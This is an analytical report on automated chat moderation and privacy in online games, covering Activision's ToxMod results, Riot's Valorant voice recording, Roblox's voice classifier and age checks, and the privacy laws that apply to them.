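Activision reported in its *Anti-Toxicity / Disruptive Behavior Progress Report* of October 2024 that its system analyses text chat in near real time and had blocked over 45 million messages since November 2023. No person could have approved each block in that time. In the same report, the company described software that passes critical player reports about usernames to the moderation team "for investigation and action". By November 2025 it was also checking usernames instantly when players created them.

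Activision wrote in January 2024 that it mutes players globally when its system detects a violation that results in voice restrictions. It credited "technology and human moderation" but did not explain who approves a mute. In November 2025, it described ToxMod and Community Sift as contributing to the "detection layer" of a larger system that includes its own enforcement technology. None of the three reports establishes whether a person decides each voice penalty or software decides alone.

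Activision counted more than 16 million warnings and other actions across voice, text and usernames in roughly the year after Black Ops 6 came out, or about 45,000 a day. At one minute per case, checking them all would take moderators about 93 eight-hour shifts a day, plus time for the cases they dismissed. A publisher of Activision's size could afford that, so the volume alone doesn't rule out human review of every penalty.

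Activision has been clearer about how it bans cheaters. In September 2026 David Andrews, who leads game security for Call of Duty, said that automated systems issue the vast majority of bans. People have reviewed those systems but don't decide each case from scratch, according to GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026). If voice penalties worked the same way, a wrongly muted player might reach a human only by appealing.

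### What Activision has reported

The table lists the main results in Activision's progress reports. The September 2026 figures come from two press accounts of that month's *Player Trust & Positive Play* report: GamerHeadlines' *Activision* (2026) and Kicevski's *Call of Duty Reports About 40% Less Harmful Voice Chat Exposure* (2026).

| Report | Exposure to abusive voice chat | Offenders | Penalties and other actions |
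|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | About 50% fewer players exposed to severe abuse since Modern Warfare III came out | 8% fewer repeat offenders, month over month | Over 2 million accounts penalised for voice chat |
| October 2024 | Down 43% since January 2024 | 67% fewer repeat voice offenders since June 2024; 80% of penalised players had not reoffended | 45 million text messages blocked |
| November 2025 | No figure | Repeat offences down 43% in Black Ops 6 and 38% in Warzone since December 2024 | Over 8 million warnings and 8.3 million stronger measures, such as chat restrictions and forced name changes |
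| September 2026 | About 40% fewer players exposed in the first six months of Black Ops 7 and Warzone than in comparable Black Ops 6 and Warzone periods | About 50% fewer offenders and 16% fewer repeat offenders | No figure in the press accounts |

The three falls in exposure have different starting points and the games differ, so it makes little sense to multiply them, which would give a total fall to about a sixth of the original level. The January 2024 figure also covers only "severe" abuse.

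If the number of offenders fell by half but the number of repeat offenders fell by only 16%, as the results for September 2026 suggest, then repeat offenders became a larger share of the total. For example, 20 repeat offenders among 100 would become about 17 among 50, raising their share from 20% to about 34%. Warnings may deter people who lose their temper once but have little effect on persistent abusers. ToxMod may also have become worse at detecting occasional offenders.

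Sources disagree about the early fall in players' exposure to toxic voice chat. Modulate (2024) gives 25% for Modern Warfare II and the free battle-royale game Warzone, and about 50% for Modern Warfare III. GamesBeat's *How ToxMod's AI impacted toxicity in Call of Duty voice chat* reverses the two figures. NYU Stern's *Hearing The Problem* (2025), a business-school case study, dates the 50% fall to late August through October 2023, before Modern Warfare III came out. Activision itself reported that the fall of about 50% had happened since the launch of Modern Warfare III, so Modulate's figures are the correct ones.

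The lower figure, 25%, is probably the better guide to ToxMod's effect. Modulate's analysis of the 2023 North American test compared a treatment group, in which Activision acted on violations, with a control group. If the 25% comes from that comparison, many of the changes that affect a game over time do not distort it. Modern Warfare III had voice moderation from the start everywhere except Asia, so its figure most likely compares later weeks with earlier ones, and the first weeks after a release may be unusually rowdy.

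Modulate also reported that at least 25% of Modern Warfare II players in the control group had encountered severe harassment, a separate figure from the 25% fall. About 90% of the offences detected were sexual or gender-based harassment, and about 10% were racial or cultural.

### Testing the claims

**ToxMod may measure its own success.** Activision's 2024 reports don't explain how the company measured exposure to abuse. The figures probably came from ToxMod, which monitors the chat and whose data Modulate used for the 2023 control group's exposure figure. If so, they exclude any abuse that ToxMod misses. If its recall dropped from 80% to 48% while players behaved as before, measured exposure would fall by roughly 40%.

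Recall could drop because players adapt. A Windows Central article about Activision's October 2024 report said some players respond to strict enforcement by becoming more discreet and trying to avoid detection, while others become more abusive in defiance. Activision could test for this by having people listen to a random sample of speech from each period, including speech that ToxMod didn't flag, and comparing the results.

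The comparisons are between different games and seasons, and players' exposure depends on how much they play as well as on how others behave. Morrier and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of exposure per match. The data cover 15.6 million matches of Team Deathmatch, the most popular multiplayer mode in Modern Warfare III, from the game's first month. ToxMod flagged 0.037% of player-matches (one player in one match). About 13 players passed through each match, so roughly one match in 200 contained flagged speech.

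If flagged speech were spread evenly, someone who played 58 matches would have a 25% chance of being in at least one match that contained it. Someone who played 33 would have a 15% chance, which is 40% lower. A new game that people play less often could therefore produce the entire fall reported in September 2026 without any change in behaviour. Players might also talk less to strangers. Black Ops 7 introduced a single setting for public voice chat, text chat, invitations and friend requests, which made it easier to avoid strangers' voices altogether.

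Some changes would push the figures up. If voice moderation reached Australia, New Zealand and Italian speakers during the Black Ops 7 period, as Activision had planned, ToxMod would have found abuse that it couldn't find before. The net effect of these influences is impossible to determine without figures for the same players, languages and number of matches.

Penalty counts don't measure the system's accuracy, because a rise may mean more abuse, better detection or more mistakes. In November 2025 Activision presented 16 million actions, over double the number two years earlier, as a sign of progress, and in September 2026 it did the same with a halving of offenders. Both claims could be true. Modulate also describes the early penalties slightly differently, as affecting "up to" 2 million accounts, where Activision counted more than 2 million.

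The finding that 80% of penalised players didn't reoffend is also compatible with many wrongful penalties. If a company muted players at random, very few would be muted again in the following months, so nearly all would appear to have reformed. Some of the 80% may also have stopped playing, and a muted player can't commit a voice offence while the mute lasts.

One figure in the November 2025 report doesn't depend on ToxMod. Activision found that social media mentions of disruptive play fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the previous five months. But those five months included the release of Black Ops 6, when far more people than usual would have been discussing the game.

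PC Gamer pointed out that the October 2024 figures all come from Activision, which has an interest in a good result. More importantly, Activision's reports of January 2024, October 2024 and November 2025 give no false positive rate, precision or appeal outcomes. Press accounts of the September 2026 report don't mention any of these either.

In the Modern Warfare III data, ToxMod flagged about 77,000 of 207 million player-matches, so it wrongly flagged at most about one in 2,700. But because abuse is rare, even a tiny false positive rate could account for many of the flags. If ToxMod wrongly flagged one harmless player-match in 10,000, more than a quarter of its flags would be mistakes. These figures count ToxMod's flags, not Activision's penalties, and human review may have removed some errors.

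If moderators review every case that ToxMod escalates, Activision could estimate the software's precision from the share they reject, and publish the figure. An audit by people who can't see ToxMod's verdict would be stronger evidence, because moderators who know the software flagged a clip may be inclined to agree with it.

### Player reports as evidence

According to Modulate, ToxMod found actionable evidence of a violation in only about 23% of player reports in Modern Warfare II and Warzone. Players may have made some of the other reports in good faith, for example about a rude remark that was within the rules, the wrong person when several were talking, or speech in a language that ToxMod didn't cover. Because ToxMod made the judgement, any violation it missed also made a well-founded report look unfounded. If it recognised only 70% of real violations and never flagged harmless speech,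 about 33% of reports would be well-founded.

ToxMod flagged roughly one in 2,700 player-matches in Modern Warfare III, while about one in four player reports in the earlier games led to something actionable. The games and units differ, so the comparison is loose, but a report seems to raise the probability of finding abuse several hundredfold. Reports are therefore a good way to decide what to check, but a poor basis for automatic penalties, because a company that muted players on one report alone could be wrong about three times in four.

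Player reports also miss much of the abuse. Activision wrote in January 2024 that, for abuse its voice system detected, "only 1 in 5 users reported the behavior". It is unclear whether this figure refers to incidents or to the people who heard them. If one incident in five led to a report, four in five went unreported. If each listener had an independent 20% chance of reporting the abuse, more incidents would have been reported, since one with five listeners would have about a 67% chance of at least one report. Either way, the figure excludes abuse that both ToxMod and the players missed.

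In Modulate's data, about half of the voice infractions in the 2023 treatment group came from first-time offenders, but only about 10% of first-offence warnings went to new or returning players. The rest went to regular players, which suggests that being new to the game does not explain most first offences. Many of these regular players may have been abusive for years, since a recorded first offence could be only the first that the newly installed system caught.

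In November 2025 Activision promised to tell players when it receives their report and when it has processed it. Its description of these notifications doesn't mention whether the accused player was penalised, so players may not learn whether the company agreed with their report.

### Do penalties change behaviour?

Activision's counts can't show what penalised players would have done without a penalty. In *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games*, Li, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) tried to find out, using data from Modern Warfare II. The researchers, from Caltech and Activision, collected reports that players filed between 1 February and 12 April 2023, with voice reports starting only on 21 March. ToxMod was not yet in use, so the cases began with players' reports, and third-party human moderators chose penalties from a fixed list that included warnings, chat restrictions and forced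 name changes.

Of the penalised players, 53.5% had offended by voice, 31.6% by text and 8.8% through their username, and 6.2% had cheated. The paper does not give the total number of players.

The researchers considered it unethical and impractical to leave randomly chosen offenders unpunished, so they used moderators' delays instead of an experiment. To exclude unfounded accusations, they kept only players whom moderators penalised within 14 days of a report. They compared players penalised on the day of the report with players penalised at least seven days later, whose behaviour while they waited showed how offenders act without a penalty. They also examined the week after the penalty to test whether penalties within three days of a report worked better than those after seven or more.

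Players who received quick penalties might already have differed from the others, so the researchers adjusted for nine gameplay measures, such as score, deaths and shooting accuracy. One model used these measures to estimate how likely each player was to receive a quick penalty, and another used them to predict the player's later behaviour. This method, doubly robust estimation, can give an unbiased result if either model is correct, provided that the measures capture every relevant difference between the players.

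| Offence | Fall in reports per match after a same-day penalty, compared with none yet | Fall in days played, same comparison | Fall in reports per match, quick penalty compared with late one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 70% | 11% | 61% |
| Offensive username | 46% | 4% | 36% |
| Offensive text chat | 31% | 5% | 42% |
| Offensive voice chat | 25% after stricter penalties, 30% after milder ones | 12% | 30% |

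Harsher penalties for voice chat reduced reports no more than milder ones did, but they cut the days played by 21%, compared with 7% for milder penalties. Reports for text chat followed a similar pattern, but that evidence is weak because over 99% of text offenders received the harsher penalty. Skilled players responded more strongly than others to every kind of penalty.

The study is more informative than a count of penalties, but its design may exaggerate the effects. The researchers mention that moderators sometimes act only after a player has collected a certain number of reports. A player who reached that number slowly would be in the late-penalty group because more reports came in during the wait. That would raise the group's report rate and make quick penalties look more effective than they were.

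Almost every voice penalty in the data included an account restriction, such as a public voice mute. A muted player can't abuse strangers by voice, so fewer reports in the following week may partly reflect the mute rather than better behaviour. The nine gameplay measures also leave out how serious the offence was, and moderators may have dealt with the worst cases first.

Li and colleagues measured only penalised players, so their results don't show whether moderation improved the game for anyone else. In Modulate's 2023 test, which addresses this more directly, the treatment group had more active players than the control group, and the gap widened between 3 and 21 days. NYU Stern cites early results from the two companies in which retention rose by 28% among players in moderated lobbies. These results suggest that the players who stayed because of moderation outnumbered the offenders who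 left. However, both come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer, and some of the extra active players could have come back anyway a few days later.

### Choosing whose voice chat to monitor

Monitoring every player in every match takes a lot of computing, so Morrier and colleagues designed a method for choosing whom to monitor at the start of each match, before anyone has spoken. The method is a bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing several machines has to decide whether to play the one that has paid best so far or try another that might pay better. The method chooses between monitoring a player, with an uncertain result, and ignoring them, which uses no computing but reveals nothing.

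The researchers set a cost *c* for monitoring one player in one match and a reward of 1 for detecting abuse. Monitoring therefore yields 1 − *c* if the player is abusive and −*c* if not. Ignoring the player yields 0. If *p* is the probability of abuse, the expected gain from monitoring is

*p*(1 − *c*) − (1 − *p*)*c* = *p* − *c*

so monitoring is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *c*. The difficulty is that, when a new game comes out, the company doesn't know *p*.

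The algorithm estimates it from eight facts that are available before the match. These cover the player's skill, the skill gap with opponents and with teammates, the presence and proportion of teammates from the player's own party, the matches played in the current session, and the reports that the player filed or received in the last 24 hours. A party is a group of people who have chosen to play together. From the matches it has already monitored, the algorithm calculates a weight for each fact:

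weights = (X′X + I)⁻¹ X′y

X has one row for each monitored player-match and one column for each fact. The list y contains a 1 where ToxMod flagged abuse and a 0 where it didn't. Adding I, the identity matrix, keeps the weights from becoming extreme when there is little data. The estimated probability for a new player is the sum of that player's eight values, each multiplied by its weight.

The algorithm then adds a bonus for uncertainty. It monitors the player if

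estimated probability + δ × standard error > *c*

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is, and the company chooses δ to set how much the algorithm explores. Suppose *c* is 0.0005 and δ is 1.5. A player's estimated probability of 0.0003 is below *c*, but if the standard error is 0.0002, the total is 0.0006, and the algorithm monitors the player to learn more. Once it has seen many similar players, the standard error might shrink to 0.00005. The total is then 0.000375, and the algorithm does not monitor such players. It updates its weights once a day.

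Morrier and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from Modern Warfare III, which covered 8.8 million players between 10 November and 10 December 2023. ToxMod had monitored all the matches in the sample, so they could simulate the month with the algorithm selecting whom to monitor and count how many of ToxMod's flags it would have caught. They compared the method with algorithms that rely on a player's past. In the best of these, the company monitors a random share of player-matches and keeps monitoring anyone it has caught at least once.

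| Share of player-matches monitored | Flags caught using past behaviour | Flags caught by the bandit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 32% |
| 20% | 36% | 55% |
| 30% | 48% | 72% |
| 50% | 66% | 85% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

If a company monitored players at random, the share of flagged abuse it found would be about the same as the share of player-matches it monitored. With the bandit, it could monitor 30% of player-matches and still find nearly three quarters of the flagged abuse, which would reduce the cost and the number of innocent players whose conversations it analyses.

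Morrier and colleagues conclude that the situation in a match predicts abuse better than a player's record does. However, the comparison may understate how well past abuse would predict further abuse without intervention, because Activision was penalising offenders during that month and a muted player couldn't offend again by voice. The researchers say future work should take past moderation into account.

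The test also treats ToxMod's flags as correct, so a catch rate of 72% means 72% of what ToxMod flagged, not 72% of all abuse. According to the researchers, ToxMod supported only English during that month, although Activision reported in January 2024 that the tool had supported Spanish and Portuguese since the game's launch. Abuse in any language that ToxMod didn't cover would count as harmless speech in the algorithm's training data.

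ToxMod's false positives could also bias the algorithm. The strongest predictor of a flag was the presence of a teammate from the player's own party, which multiplied the odds by nearly five with other factors held constant. People may become more abusive among friends, but they may also talk more or insult each other in fun. If ToxMod flags that banter as abuse, the algorithm will monitor groups of friends more often and collect more false positives, which will reinforce its estimate. To break this cycle, the company would need people to judge clips from a random sample of players, including those the algorithm would not have selected.

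## Valorant and Roblox: voice recordings and age checks

A company that checks its voice-moderation system against a random sample of speech has to record players whom nobody has accused, so better evidence about errors means giving up some privacy. Riot Games and Roblox have published enough about their data to show how this works in practice. Riot records voice chat in its team shooter Valorant. Roblox scans voice chat and estimates users' ages from their faces. Tens of millions of people a day, many of them children, use its platform to play games that other users have built.

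### What companies can collect

| Data | Use in moderation | What a company can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | Scoring messages in context and proving what a player typed | Score each message as it arrives and store none, which leaves nothing to check on appeal |
| Match metadata, such as teams, times and movement | Linking a report to the right player and detecting sabotage | Moderate chat only |
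| Raw audio | Detecting spoken abuse and settling disputes about it | Rely on reports and let players mute each other |
| Transcripts | Searching and reviewing speech quickly | Score the audio directly, or have moderators listen to it |
| Features computed from the voice, such as volume and emotion | Recognising a hostile tone | Judge the words alone and miss some sarcasm |
| Penalty history | Raising the penalty for repeat offenders | Give the same penalty for every offence of the same kind |
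| Age data | Separating children from adults | Apply the strictest chat rules to everyone |

To escalate a penalty, a company needs a short record of the date, the rule broken and the earlier sanction. It does not need the old recording once the time for an appeal has passed.

None of these uses requires a voiceprint, because the company already knows which account sent the audio and can penalise it. A voiceprint would help only with narrower tasks, such as recognising a banned player who returns with a new account.

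The company collects some of the data from players and infers the rest, including emotion scores, toxicity scores and estimated ages. Melhart, Togelius and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Ethics of AI in Games* that the law protects inferred data much less than data collected directly. They suggest that an inaccurate inference could infringe a person's rights, but players would struggle to prove it because outsiders can rarely audit the models.

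### Valorant: from reports to automatic detection

Riot announced in late April 2021 that it would record voice chat, according to Psychology of Games' *Watching Eyes and Listening Ears in Valorant* (2022). Its new privacy notice applied to players of all its games, but it planned to record only in Valorant. If a player reported someone's speech, Riot would store the relevant audio in the region where the account was registered and check it against the rules. It would delete the audio if it found no violation or if nobody filed a report in time. If it found a violation, it would keep the audio until it had given the penalised player access and reviewers no longer needed it. Riot promised, "We won't actively monitor your live game comms."

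Players who objected to being recorded could turn voice chat off. PC Gamer's *Riot will start recording Valorant voice chat to root out toxic players* called this only technically an opt-out, because players in a team shooter need to coordinate. Riot records only its own voice channels, so friends can talk on another service, but a player matched with strangers has no such alternative.

On 13 July 2022 Riot started recording English voice chat in North America to train its language models. It said in its *VALORANT Voice Evaluation Update* that it would not use these recordings to handle reports. So Riot first used the system on players whether or not anyone had reported them, and for a purpose that its 2021 announcement had barely mentioned. In that announcement Riot gave reports as the reason for listening, though it also warned players that their voice logs were "subject to recording and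 potential processing".

A test version that could act on reports followed in North America in February 2023. Riot then planned to extend it, still in English only, to the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America, and later to Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Brazil. Players in some regions would see a notice that let them refuse recording, but those who refused would lose voice chat.

Riot Games now lists these retention periods for Valorant:

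| Material | How long Riot keeps it |
|---|---|
| Audio that nobody reports | At least 24 hours |
| Audio of a reported conversation | 7 days |
| Audio that led to a penalty | 2 years |
| Transcripts, which Riot creates only after a report or a detected violation | 2 years, or 7 years in Brazil |

Riot's earlier notice tied audio retention to the length of the penalty, up to two years. The current list does not, so a one-day chat restriction may leave a recording on file for two years.

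The rules about listening have also changed. Riot now says that it has systems to detect abusive speech, that players it catches will "automatically" receive a restriction or worse, and that reports can be manual or automated. The software can't find a violation in an unreported conversation without analysing it, so the 2021 promise not to monitor live chat no longer describes the system well. Riot says it never creates transcripts of most conversations, so the software must either score the audio directly or discard its transcripts at once. Riot doesn't say which, or whether a person listens to a clip before the penalty takes effect.

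The retention periods make false positives easier to check than false negatives. A player with a 365-day ban can appeal while the recording still exists, so Riot can find and reverse a mistaken ban. If the software or a reviewer wrongly dismisses a report, Riot deletes the audio after a week and keeps only the transcript, which lacks the speaker's tone. Riot promised in 2022 that it could correct both kinds of error, but its announcements give no error rates for either.

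### Zero Harm in Comms: pooling chat data

In November 2022 Riot and Ubisoft announced a joint research project, Zero Harm in Comms. According to Ubisoft, it aimed to build a shared database of in-game data, with shared labels, for training AI tools that detect abuse. Yves Jacquier, head of Ubisoft's research division La Forge, and Wesley Kerr, Riot's head of technology research, conceived the project and hoped other companies would join.

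Ubisoft's own classifier, ToxBuster, shows why a publisher might want more data. It had few examples of threats to learn from and was poor at recognising them. Several publishers together could collect many more examples of rare kinds of abuse. ToxBuster also performed well on a second recent game without extra training, so data from one publisher's games may well be useful for another's.

Ubisoft described the database as anonymised. Rock Paper Shotgun noted that the companies aimed to "guarantee the ethics and privacy" of the project but hadn't specified whether it covered text, voice or both. When PC Gamer asked in *'It all started with a missed beer'* how the data was anonymous, Jacquier replied, "We are working on that", and called the project a first step.

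Account names are easy to remove, and ToxBuster works without them, but players also type their own names, phone numbers and social media accounts into chat. Anyone with another copy of a conversation, such as a recorded livestream, can match the words to the people who wrote them. Automatic tools can delete names and numbers, but they will miss some, and they may remove evidence when the abuse consists of publishing someone's address.

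Voice is even harder to anonymise because a listener may recognise the speaker. Replacing recordings with transcripts would solve this but lose the tone of voice. A shared database also weakens promises about deletion, because one company's retention period doesn't apply to copies its partners hold unless they agree to the same limit.

### Roblox's voice classifier

Riot has published little about how its software works, while Roblox has released its voice classifier for anyone to download, with error rates for 30 languages.

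When Roblox began work on voice moderation, it had almost no labelled speech, and collecting thousands of hours in each language by hand would have taken years. Roblox's *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) describes how its engineers used software to label the speech instead. The software first split recordings into short pieces wherever it detected silence. A speech-recognition model then transcribed each piece, and Roblox's existing text filter labelled the transcript. The filter combined a version of the language model DistilBERT with rules that search for particular patterns.

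The engineers didn't trust these labels for the final test, so Roblox's moderators labelled a smaller set of recordings for that purpose.

Transcribing all voice chat would have been too slow and expensive. The engineers therefore used the machine-labelled speech to train a smaller model that scores up to 15 seconds of sound without transcribing it. Its categories were profanity, bullying, discrimination, dating and "other", which covered rare violations such as references to drugs or self-harm. To make the model faster, they used distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The distilled model needed 50 milliseconds to process each second of speech, about half as long as their first attempt took.

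Roblox points out that abuse depends on volume and tone as well as words, but labels that come from transcripts reflect only the words. If a player says "nice shot" with contempt, the pipeline labels the clip harmless, and the classifier trains on that label. Speech recognition errors also affect the labels, so if the recogniser often mishears an accent, the classifier may learn the same mistake.

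For the third version, released in 2026, Roblox added 29,000 hours of human-labelled speech to 250,000 hours labelled by software, according to its *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026). Human labels can correct some of the software's mistakes, but they require people to listen to players' chat. Hearing 29,000 hours once would take one person more than 14 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 article explains whether the speakers could refuse this use of their voices.

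Roblox measures recall, the share of violations the classifier catches, at a threshold where it wrongly flags 1% of acceptable clips. Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025) reports English recall of 30.9% for the first version and 59.1% for the second. The third version's English recall is 67.9%. The first version's average precision, which averages precision over all thresholds, was 94.48% on Roblox's own test, but at a 1% false positive rate that version missed more than two thirds of violations. Roblox had reported a similar average precision on speech with many violations, like that in abuse reports, and warned that false positives are more likely when the classifier scans all voice chat.

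Precision depends on how common violations are, so the published precision figures for different languages are not directly comparable. The formula that links precision, recall and prevalence can be rearranged to reveal the share of violations in each test set:

p / (1 − p) = (q / r) × precision / (1 − precision)

Here p is the prevalence, q the false positive rate and r the recall. For English, (0.01 / 0.679) × (0.685 / 0.315) is 0.032, so about 3.1% of the test clips were violations. The first two columns of figures in the table come from Roblox, and the other two are calculated from those.

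| Language | Recall | Precision | Violations in the test set | Precision if 3.1% of clips were violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.9% | 68.5% | 3.1% | 69% |
| German | 67.4% | 66.5% | 2.9% | 68% |
| Spanish | 59.7% | 68.7% | 3.5% | 66% |
| Polish | 75.2% | 94.9% | 20% | 71% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 88.8% | 17% | 55% |
| Arabic | 30.2% | 79.5% | 11% | 49% |
| Czech | 29.5% | 67.1% | 6.5% | 49% |

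Most of the large gap between the classifier's published precision in Polish and in English comes from the test clips. The classifier serves Russian players worse than its published precision suggests. It misses more than 60% of violations in Russian, and nearly half its flags would be wrong if violations were equally common in every language's test clips. It catches fewer than 40% of violations in 12 of the 30 languages. The figures exclude disruptive audio.

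A 1% false positive rate applies to each clip, not each player. A player who says nothing abusive in 100 clips (at most 25 minutes of speech) has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. Roblox's systems handle 10,000 requests a second at peak times. If each request were one clip and Roblox used this setting, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 100 clips a second.

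Roblox began with what it called conservative thresholds, which reduce wrong flags but miss more abuse. A separate model determines the consequence, starting with a warning, so a single error has little effect on a player. A repeated error, such as a mispronounced word that the classifier always mislabels as a slur, could still lead to a harsher penalty.

Roblox reported in 2024 that severe voice-abuse reports fell by 15.3% after the first rollout. In 2026 it reported that US abuse reports per hour of speech had fallen by over 50% after it launched notifications. These figures don't depend on the classifier's output, so they are better evidence than a count of flags, but they could also fall if players reported less. Roblox also claimed that its system detects violations more accurately than human moderation, but the 2024 article gives no comparison to support this, and its test treated moderators'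 labels as correct.

### Roblox's age checks

Roblox announced in November 2025 that users would have to pass an age check before they could chat. The requirement began in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December and in the rest of the world in January 2026. Users take a video selfie in the Roblox app, and software from the company Persona estimates their age from it. They can show an identity document instead.

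Roblox then assigns each user to one of six age groups: under 9, 9–12, 13–15, 16–17, 18–20, and 21 or older. Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026) says that, by default, users can chat with their own group and the groups directly above and below it. Children under 9 need a parent's consent to chat. Users aged 13 or over can also chat more freely with people they know through Trusted Connections. In a later letter to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Roblox gave slightly different ranges, in which 16- and 17-year-olds can chat with people aged 13 to 24. The system is meant to separate adults from children under 16, so it deliberately allows some contact between adults and older teenagers. Voice chat is unavailable to children under 13.

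Roblox reports a mean absolute error of 1.4 years for users under 18, based on tests by the Age Check Certification Scheme in the UK. This is the average gap between estimated and true age, in either direction. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many children end up in the wrong age group, which the average alone doesn't measure. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.75 years. If users in the 13–15 group are also spread evenly over its three years, the software would place only about 55% of them correctly. Most of the rest would land in a neighbouring group. A user aged fifteen and a half would have about an 8% chance of being taken for an adult.

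The real errors may not follow a bell curve, and accuracy may vary by age. Still, an error of 1.4 years is large compared with age groups that are two to four years wide. The figure also covers only users under 18, but the most dangerous mistake is classifying an adult as a child. MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism* mentions a 23-year-old whom the system placed in the 16–17 group. Under the January rules, that person could chat with 13-year-olds.

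People have also deceived the system. MediaPost describes an underage player who drew a beard and wrinkles on their face, and another who held up a picture of the singer Kurt Cobain and was classed as 21 or older. According to 9to5Mac, Wired found eBay sellers offering accounts already verified as belonging to children as young as 9, for as little as $4. A one-time check can't prevent this, because the buyer never has to show their face.

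Roblox responds by monitoring how people play, and may ask for another check if a user's behaviour over time doesn't fit their estimated age. This could expose some bought accounts, but it requires Roblox to infer age from play patterns, and an adult who plays like a child may pass unnoticed.

Correcting a mistake can also require more data than the original check did. A user whose age the software estimates as 18 or older can reset the result once, and a parent can correct a child's age once, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox shows off Persona age estimation as it launches age-based accounts*. Anyone with a government identity document can use it to correct the record. The 23-year-old classed as 16 or 17 would not qualify for the reset and would probably have to submit an identity document to correct the error.

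Persona processes the age-check images and deletes them immediately afterwards, according to Roblox (2025). For an earlier, voluntary check that gave users aged 13 and over access to unfiltered chat, Persona kept the data for 30 days, as reported in The Record's *Roblox introduces age estimation technology for unfiltered chats*. Immediate deletion is a clear improvement, but users have to trust that it happens, because the test result Roblox quotes concerns accuracy, not deletion. Persona says that its scan data doesn't uniquely identify anyone, according to PCrisk's *Roblox age verification*. Roblox keeps the age group that the check produces, which it needs to decide who can talk to whom.

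Roblox's *About Facial Age Estimation* calls the checks "entirely optional", although chat doesn't work without one. In the three countries where the requirement began, more than 50% of daily users had completed a check by January. The rest, possibly close to half, couldn't chat. Riot's players also have to give up data if they want to chat.

It is still uncertain whether the checks protect children. In February 2026, after the worldwide rollout, researchers from the advocacy group Fairplay used test accounts registered as under 13 and could chat freely with strangers. Fortune (2026) reported that they encountered sexual references and racial slurs within minutes. The test suggests that the filters let through abuse that age groups alone can't prevent, but it doesn't prove that adults reached the accounts, because Roblox allows strangers of similar ages to chat. Roblox told Ofcom that it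 was still assessing the overall effect of the checks.

### Privacy law

The main European law on personal data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It requires a company to have a legal ground for using personal data, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The company may collect only the data it needs for its stated purpose, must delete the data when that purpose ends, and may not reuse it for an incompatible purpose. People can request a copy of their data. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to give reasons for penalties.

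A recording of a player's voice is personal data under the GDPR. Stricter rules apply to biometric data that a company uses to identify someone uniquely. These rules would cover a voiceprint for recognising banned players, but normally not a recording that moderators only listen to. They also do not cover a face scan used only to estimate age.

The requirement that consent be freely given causes the most difficulty for games. If players lose voice chat by refusing, it is doubtful whether their agreement counts, and a company would be safer relying on its legitimate interest in preventing abuse. It would then have to show that it couldn't achieve the same result with less data. Melhart and colleagues doubt that the law works well in games, because players often don't notice that a game is collecting data and tend to think they are anonymous.

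In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires services to obtain a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In the presentation *Challenges inhibiting platforms from effective moderation*, Mike Pappas, chief executive of ToxMod's maker Modulate, argues that COPPA treats a voice clip alone as personal information. In his view, this has led platforms to collect nothing, even at the expense of safety, because regulators have enforced privacy rules more strictly than safety rules.

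In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $275 million to settle US government claims that it had collected data from Fortnite players under 13 without their parents' consent. It also had to switch off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers. Pappas, who sells voice moderation, reads the settlement as a sign that COPPA is about protecting children, not only their privacy. This reading suits his business, but the order did treat unprotected chat as a harm in itself.

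British regulation also pushes companies to collect more data. Ofcom asked Roblox to use highly effective age checks to stop adults contacting children they don't know. Roblox replied that UK law did not specifically require this and that it had acted voluntarily. It also told Ofcom that it does not encrypt communication and that its software looks for grooming in text and voice.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to give written notice and obtain consent before it collects a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry. Individuals can sue and claim up to $5,000 for a violation. In *Call of Duty Investigation*, lawyers working with the site ClassAction.org sought clients among Illinois residents who had used voice chat in Call of Duty: Warzone, Modern Warfare II or Modern Warfare III. The lawyers said they had "reason to believe" that Activision had collected voiceprints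 without proper consent. Their claim is not a court finding, and they earn money only if they win.

Modulate would argue that ToxMod doesn't identify speakers or create voiceprints. Amazon argued similarly when it was sued over Alexa, saying that "voice recordings and transcripts are not 'voiceprints'", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A later ruling in Delgado v. Meta Platforms weakens this argument. A federal court in California refused to decide the case in Meta's favour before trial, though it hasn't found Meta liable. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg concludes that companies face a real risk if they process voice data in ways that could identify people, even if they never use it for that. Companies whose software computes detailed features of a voice may therefore have to show that those features couldn't be used to recognise the speaker.

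### Activision's patent application: a new use for voice chat

Companies may also want voice data for purposes other than moderation. On 12 November 2026 the US patent office published an application from Activision for a system that learns from players' voice chat how to make computer-controlled characters talk. As 松本 (2026) describes it in *『CoD』など展開のActivision、ボイスチャットをAIに学習させる特許出願*, the system continuously monitors game data and voice chat, and links events to players' reactions, such as a cheer after a kill or a scream at sudden gunfire. One example covers the period from ten seconds before an event to ten seconds after it.

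That limit is less strict than it sounds. In a busy shooter, 30 separate events would account for ten minutes of audio, a large part of a typical match.

The application also mentions audio from independent voice services such as Discord, TeamSpeak and Ventrilo. It describes profiles that include a player's language, location and engagement with the game. It also describes a language model that Activision could adjust by analysing players' spending. The generated voices could serve players who have no microphone or have a disability, as well as computer-controlled characters.

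According to Multiplayer.it's *I nemici IA di Call of Duty potrebbero imparare a provocare*, the aim is to copy how players speak, including their taunts, but not the sound of any individual's voice. A filter would keep the characters from learning serious insults. It would need to solve the same problem as a moderation classifier, and any insult it missed could end up in a character's training.

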